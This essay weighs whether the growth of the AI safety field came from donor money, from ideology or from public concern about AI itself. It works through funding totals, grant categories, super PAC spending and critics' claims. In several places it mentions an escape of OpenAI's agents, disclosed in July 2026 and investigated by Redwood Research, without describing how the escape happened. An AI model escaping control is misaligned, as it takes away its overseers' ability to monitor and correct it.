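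Weiss-Blatt based her argument on total funding rather than particular jobs. Techdirt's *2023* reports her estimate that year, drawn from effective altruism's own websites and public donation databases, that the movement had put half a billion dollars into work on existential risk from AI since 2014. In a later post on X, saved in the link collection *Test Information Space*, she said that this total and a newer one of $883 million had left out $665 million at the Future of Life Institute. Adding it brought them to roughly $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, which she summarised as "over $1 billion". Most of the $665 million was a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum. More than half of the $1.1 billion was therefore money that one organisation had received, so the total gives little indication of how much had reached researchers or campaigners by then.

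In November 2025, Sacks used the billion-dollar figure to explain public distrust of AI, not the growth of AI safety. A month earlier, Zeff (2025) reported in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* that Sacks and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had both suggested that some AI safety groups were serving themselves or hidden billionaires. The groups called this an attempt to intimidate critics.

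By autumn 2026 the accusation was of a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown, as Wang (2026) put it in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation for the *Stanford Review*. Wang traces the links of the two non-profits that helped to organise *Pacing the Frontier*, the letter signed by 1,300 AI company employees. Page Hedley, who co-leads one of them, Guidelight AI Standards, has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015 and was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. But Hedley worked at Longview in 2024 and 2025, after the FTX fund collapsed in 2022.

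Most of the links Wang documents are probably real, but they would exist even if nobody had planned a campaign. In a field of about 1,100 people with a handful of funders, almost any two organisations share a donor or a former employee. A lack of personal ties would therefore count against coordination, but their presence does little to establish it. Decisive evidence would be a message, sent before OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the agents' escape on 21 July 2026, that proposed using such an incident to demand a slowdown.

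A similar dispute followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic that September and warned in a widely read post that the AI companies were gambling with human survival. Goertzel (2026), an AI researcher, argues in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that Coxon had belonged to an organised movement before working at OpenAI or Anthropic, and that the movement helped to stage the announcement. He also thinks Coxon's fear is heartfelt. If Goertzel is right on both points, the case is better evidence for ideas as a cause than for money, because Coxon left two months before his shares vested.

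Some critics' evidence now includes money that nobody has given yet. Pirate Wires' *meet effective altruisms new kingmakers* (2026) warns that well over $100 billion of equity pledged to philanthropy could become available once the AI companies list their shares. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* cites an estimate of $370 billion in new philanthropic assets from the listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. These sums may matter a lot for the field's future, but they can't explain why it grew between 2015 and 2026.

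### Inside the $2.879 billion

Weiss-Blatt's total reached $2.879 billion in October 2026, nearly six times her figure for 2023. She attributes about $2.03 billion of it to Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. A narrower count, limited to individually listed grants, puts the foundation's contribution at about $305 million. The foundation's own statements imply a figure close to the larger one.

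Coefficient Giving says in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Campos and Schiff's figure of $330 million by 2023 covers the earlier years.

| Period | Coefficient Giving's AI safety money | Status in October 2026 |
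|---|---|---|
| To 2023 | $330 million | Awarded |
| 2024 | $168 million | Committed |
| 2025 | $351 million | Committed |
| 2026 | More than $1,000 million | Partly a projection |
| Total | More than $1,849 million | Mixed |

The sum is within about $180 million of Weiss-Blatt's figure, and grants for AI policy, which the foundation's statement may not cover, could account for some of the difference. But about half of the $2.03 billion dates from 2026. The foundation committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, more than in all of 2025. Commitments can also take years to be paid out as salaries. Almost none of the 2026 money can have paid the people McAleese counted in 2025 or funded the growth in papers from 2023 onwards.

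The way grants are classified affects the totals even when no projections are involved. For 2024, the grants database lists about $28 million for technical AI safety, while the foundation's own total, which includes security and field-building, is $168 million. Two people can therefore honestly cite figures that differ by a factor of six for the same funder and year. Longterm Wiki (2026) quotes another narrow estimate, $336 million between 2017 and 2024, which is about 12% of the foundation's giving over the period and well below the $498 million in the first two rows of the table.

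Weiss-Blatt's total also includes transfers, so it can count the same dollar twice. Longview, for example, recommends grants and passes on donors' money. A list that included both the FTX fund's $17.9 million for Longview and the grants Longview made with it would show up to $35.8 million, when only $17.9 million had entered the field. Gifts that sit in an endowment enter the total years before they pay for any work.

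Spending projections also come from inside the field. For example, *ai safety funder bulletin* (2026) estimated Longview's 2026 giving by doubling the increase in Longview's published total over about half a year. That is a sensible way to tell applicants where money may be available, but quoting the result as money already spent would repeat the error in the critics' total.

### What the critics get right

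Even by the narrow count, AI safety depends unusually heavily on one source of money. Semafor reports that the fortune of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supplied most of the $7 billion that Coefficient Giving has granted across all its causes. The foundation dominated the acknowledgements in safety papers, and 60% of the people in its 2023 survey named a programme its team was funding. It also funds CSET, whose Emerging Technology Observatory tracks the growth of safety research.

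Few people decide how to spend this money. In *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a member of the foundation's AI staff wrote that dozens of philanthropists hope to give tens of billions of dollars over the next several years, but most of it is waiting on "a tiny number" of advisers. This account from inside the foundation supports the critics' point about concentration.

Dependence on one funder matters most for organisations whose job is to be independent. Stan reports that Redwood Research, the non-profit that investigated the escape of OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving expects much of its future money to come from people who became rich through AI companies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen, who works on funding for the field, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn also have much of their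 wealth tied up in AI, so a crash could cut the field's funding from nearly every source at once.

Safety donors also fund journalists. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places reporters at *TIME*, Bloomberg, the *Guardian* and other newsrooms and pays their salaries with money from several of these donors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. The fellows then amplify the donors' concerns, according to the article. Comparing their stories with those of colleagues on the same beat would show whether the fellowship changes coverage or mostly attracts reporters who already wanted to write about the dangers of AI.

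The concentration of funding is most useful for explaining the field's character: which topics have paid staff, which groups can risk annoying a company, and who is available to advise a senator. It explains the field's size much less well, and the public's worries even less well, since most people have never met a grantee.

### Concern that follows from AI itself

Defenders of AI safety usually reply that people worry about AI because of AI itself. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes the Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism as a way to discredit a much broader anxiety before it leads to legislation. The article cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Few of these people can be effective altruists. In a 2024 survey of the movement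 that the article also cites, the average age was 32, about 69% were male and 70% leaned left.

The poll shows that the fear has spread far beyond the movement, but not how it spread. People might have picked it up from chatbots, films, Hinton, or a very effective campaign. Sacks's comparison of China and the United States has the same weakness. Nolan and Forlini note that anti-AI sentiment seems to have grown since the administration began its campaign, but other events that month could easily explain the growth too.

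The timing of public attention doesn't fit either account well. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, says Coxon's post had 173 million views within a few weeks and cites polling from Blue Rose Research, which suggests that AI's importance to the public rose more in one week than in the previous year. That year included the agents' escape and much technical progress, so public attention doesn't rise steadily with capability progress. It took one person's resignation and an argument that people could repeat to get the public's attention. But readers took Coxon seriously partly because he had been building the systems, and the same post about a language model from 2019 would probably have attracted little attention.

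Warnings from scientists are better evidence than polls, though some warnings are stronger evidence than others. Hinton gave up a job to speak freely. Amodei, Altman and Musk, who all endorsed ways of "pacing" AI development in September 2026, run companies that new rules might help or hurt. Nafeez Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid*, argues that AI firms use unproven warnings of extinction to justify restrictions on smaller rivals. The Berkeley researcher Deborah Raji similarly objected in 2023 that a proposal to license advanced AI companies would entrench the largest ones. Open Philanthropy's spokesman replied that the rules would burden those companies and spare start-ups. This dispute is about who would gain from a rule, and the danger could be real either way.

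### The opposition's money

Johnston asked whether the backlash against AI safety was as spontaneous as it looked. Johnston used AI tools to help collect more than 10,000 tweets from dozens of accounts and sort them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or criticising the testing organisation METR. All nine spiked immediately after Coxon's resignation. Many of the loudest accounts had links to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or political groups that the AI industry supports.

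Johnston concedes that AI safety groups are also well funded and that several prolific critics have no known industry ties. Keyword searches for a narrative find the people who promote it, so the study shows who the loudest critics were, but not how many ordinary people agreed with them. The simultaneous spike doesn't prove coordination either, because everybody was reacting to the same resignation. Almost the same objections apply to Wang's investigation.

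The opposition's funding is easier to establish. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates), launched in 2025 to discourage AI regulation. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that it began with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. According to Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem*, Sacks endorsed another group, Innovation Council Action, which planned to spend over $100 million on Republican candidates.

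Readers can make the same mistakes with these sums as with Weiss-Blatt's totals. Guardrails Alliance's *Who's behind it*, a campaign page against Leading the Future, credits Marc Andreessen with more than $75 million by adding his firm's contributions to his own. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups competing over AI policy, lists $25 million for Andreessen and another $25 million for his partner Ben Horowitz. Gage also reports that industry-friendly committees had spent $27.9 million by early November, while committees that favoured safety rules or campaigned against the industry's power had spent $44.4 million. Critics of the industry will naturally quote what Leading the Future raised, while critics of AI safety will quote what each side spent.

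Much of the money on both sides came from AI companies or their leaders. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, while Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, the non-profit behind several pro-safety committees. Because the industry is funding opposing campaigns, it is hard to defend any explanation that assumes AI companies all want the same thing.

The November 2026 midterms also show how easily money gets credit for an outcome. Two anti-industry committees targeted ten candidates, and all ten lost. But most were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave. The pro-safety network that Anthropic funded makes a better comparison because it backed candidates in both parties. Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost, so the results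 followed party far more closely than money. Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered.

### Critics who blame the ideology

Critics on the left explain AI safety's rise in different ways. Gebru and Torres stress ideology. *Whose Safety?* summarises their argument that the philosophies behind AI safety descend partly from the eugenics movement of the early 20th century and share its preoccupation with ranking intelligence. In this account, believers imagine a technology powerful enough to create paradise, and therefore powerful enough to end humanity. Their fear of apocalypse then becomes a reason to build the technology first rather than to stop.

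Unlike the money account, this one explains why people who feared advanced AI founded companies to build it. It is also a reasonable explanation for the field's priorities. Of the 2,182 safety papers that Silva and Oduro identified, 8 mention race, and only 11% mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. They quote Hinton, who thought that digital intelligence replacing humanity was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination.

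Ideology has the same problem as Bostrom's book in explaining the growth, because both existed long before safety papers took off. Silva and Oduro write that safety gained its position "through political and monetary influence". Their counts show that safety overtook ethics but don't test that explanation, since the counts would look the same if researchers had been responding to the arrival of chatbots. Silva and Oduro are more careful with their main hypotheses, stating in advance which results would prove them wrong.

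Other critics on the left focus on attention. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Politico that Congress tends to act on a technology once and then lose interest, so time spent on extinction takes time away from people AI is harming now. The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi don't settle this, because they tested the public, not Congress.

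Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) makes almost the opposite complaint, that the money mostly supports a small and privileged subculture of conferences, think tanks and fellowships. If so, the money may have created many jobs without buying much influence.

### Different answers for different audiences

People who build the AI safety field explain its growth differently to different listeners, and they tell donors and recruits what money achieved. The foundation's recruiting post says a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in their first year and fund "dozens or hundreds of people" to work full time. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* mentions a summary of its "biggest wins" that staff prepared for its change of name. 80,000 Hours argues that the field would have grown much less without deliberate recruitment.

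The emphasis changes when journalists ask about influence. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson told Roytburg that leaders "across the political spectrum" already shared its view of the risks. In 2023 another spokesman, Mike Levine, told Politico that the foundation had played no active role in screening, training or placing the first Horizon fellows. Yet according to a page on the foundation's website, fellows would be drafting legislation and educating members of Congress. A 2022 document invited candidates who shared the foundation's interest in catastrophic risks, although it also said no particular worldview was required.

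Both answers could be true if they are about different outcomes. Money may have paid for most of the field's early jobs while AI itself caused most of the public's concern. But if hundreds of people would have joined the field because of ChatGPT anyway, donors should count fewer careers as the result of their grants. If grants did create those careers, the field's leaders cannot dismiss critics who say that donors decided who would be there to advise governments.

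Not everybody in the movement follows this pattern. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reports that the genetics researcher Nadav Brandes, at a conference in New York in October 2026, told a reporter that nobody would take the issue very seriously without the field's "pioneers". That is a strong public claim for the influence of ideas. Insiders can also be frank about the field's distance from ordinary people. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says the field chose to work largely behind the scenes, which left a vacuum for industry lobbyists and populists. Weiss-Blatt could quote that in support of the description "top down".

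Critics have a similar problem, because they describe the movement as both fringe and powerful. The *New York Post* called effective altruism a "wacky cult" and the *Daily Caller* called it a "cartel", though a cult's odd beliefs ought to limit its appeal and a cartel controls a market. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes METR's chief executive as holding fringe views, and also describes safety experts as using allies in government, industry and the media to become overseers of AI. These descriptions don't strictly contradict each other, since a small group with odd opinions and rich friends can be powerful, but critics go wrong when they use whichever one suits the occasion. If the concern exists only because donors paid for it, the movement has persuaded nobody and should collapse without them. That conflicts with the claim that the movement can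 turn a whole country against a technology, which would require arguments that appeal to people it never paid.

Critics also disagree about whether the money helps or hurts the AI companies. Sacks accuses the donors of trying to hold American AI back. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, thinks the movement has grown too close to the companies to hold them back. Critics in Politico in 2023 feared that the movement's proposals would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competition. If support for regulation is taken to show both that safety donors want to cripple the AI companies and that they want to protect them, it is not evidence for either.

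### Checks that apply to everyone

A claim about what made AI safety grow should specify how growth is measured. "The movement spent $2.879 billion" can mean that donors paid it, promised it, moved it between organisations or expect to give it by December. "People are worried about AI" can refer to poll answers, votes or career changes. Sacks used spending figures to explain public opinion, while defenders of the field often use public opinion to explain away spending.

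A claim about funding or support should also specify its denominator. Jacobin reports that nearly $490 million of Coefficient Giving's roughly $840 million in grants in 2025, or 58%, went to long-term and existential risk, against about $150 million for global health and development. Zachary Robinson, who runs the Centre for Effective Altruism, told the news agency AFP (republished by eNCA) that global health has for many years received much more money than AI. Both can be right, because Jacobin's figures cover one funder in one year and Robinson's statement covers the whole movement over many. Peter Singer, a founder of the movement, writes in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026) that it has majority support "among those who are familiar with its tenets", which leaves out everybody who has never heard of it.

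Third, a claim should state a counterfactual and give it a date, which few public claims do. Politico could document that Horizon paid a Senate fellow, but the claim that Horizon changed policy also requires a view about whether the job would otherwise have gone to an industry lobbyist's former colleague, a fellow from another programme that places technologists in Congress, or nobody.

Finally, the person making the claim should be able to describe evidence that would count against it.

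| Claim | Usual evidence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Donors manufactured distrust of AI | Funding totals, the gap between China and the United States | Equal distrust in countries where safety donors spent almost nothing |
| Activists planned the slowdown campaign in advance | Shared employers and funders | Drafts and messages showing that employees began the letter only after the agents' escape |
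| Concern follows from AI itself | Polls, scientists' warnings | Concern that rises after campaigns but not after major AI releases |
| Industry created the backlash | Industry-linked accounts, political donations | Critics without industry ties making the same attacks first and in similar numbers |
| Ideology drove the field's growth | Shared vocabulary and intellectual ancestry | Equally fast growth among researchers who had never met the ideology |

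Some of these tests need private messages, but others are easier. Weiss-Blatt could publish her total broken down into money paid, money committed, transfers and projections. Coefficient Giving could report its payments by year and purpose, using the same categories each year. Pollsters could ask the 63% where they first heard that AI might destroy humanity.
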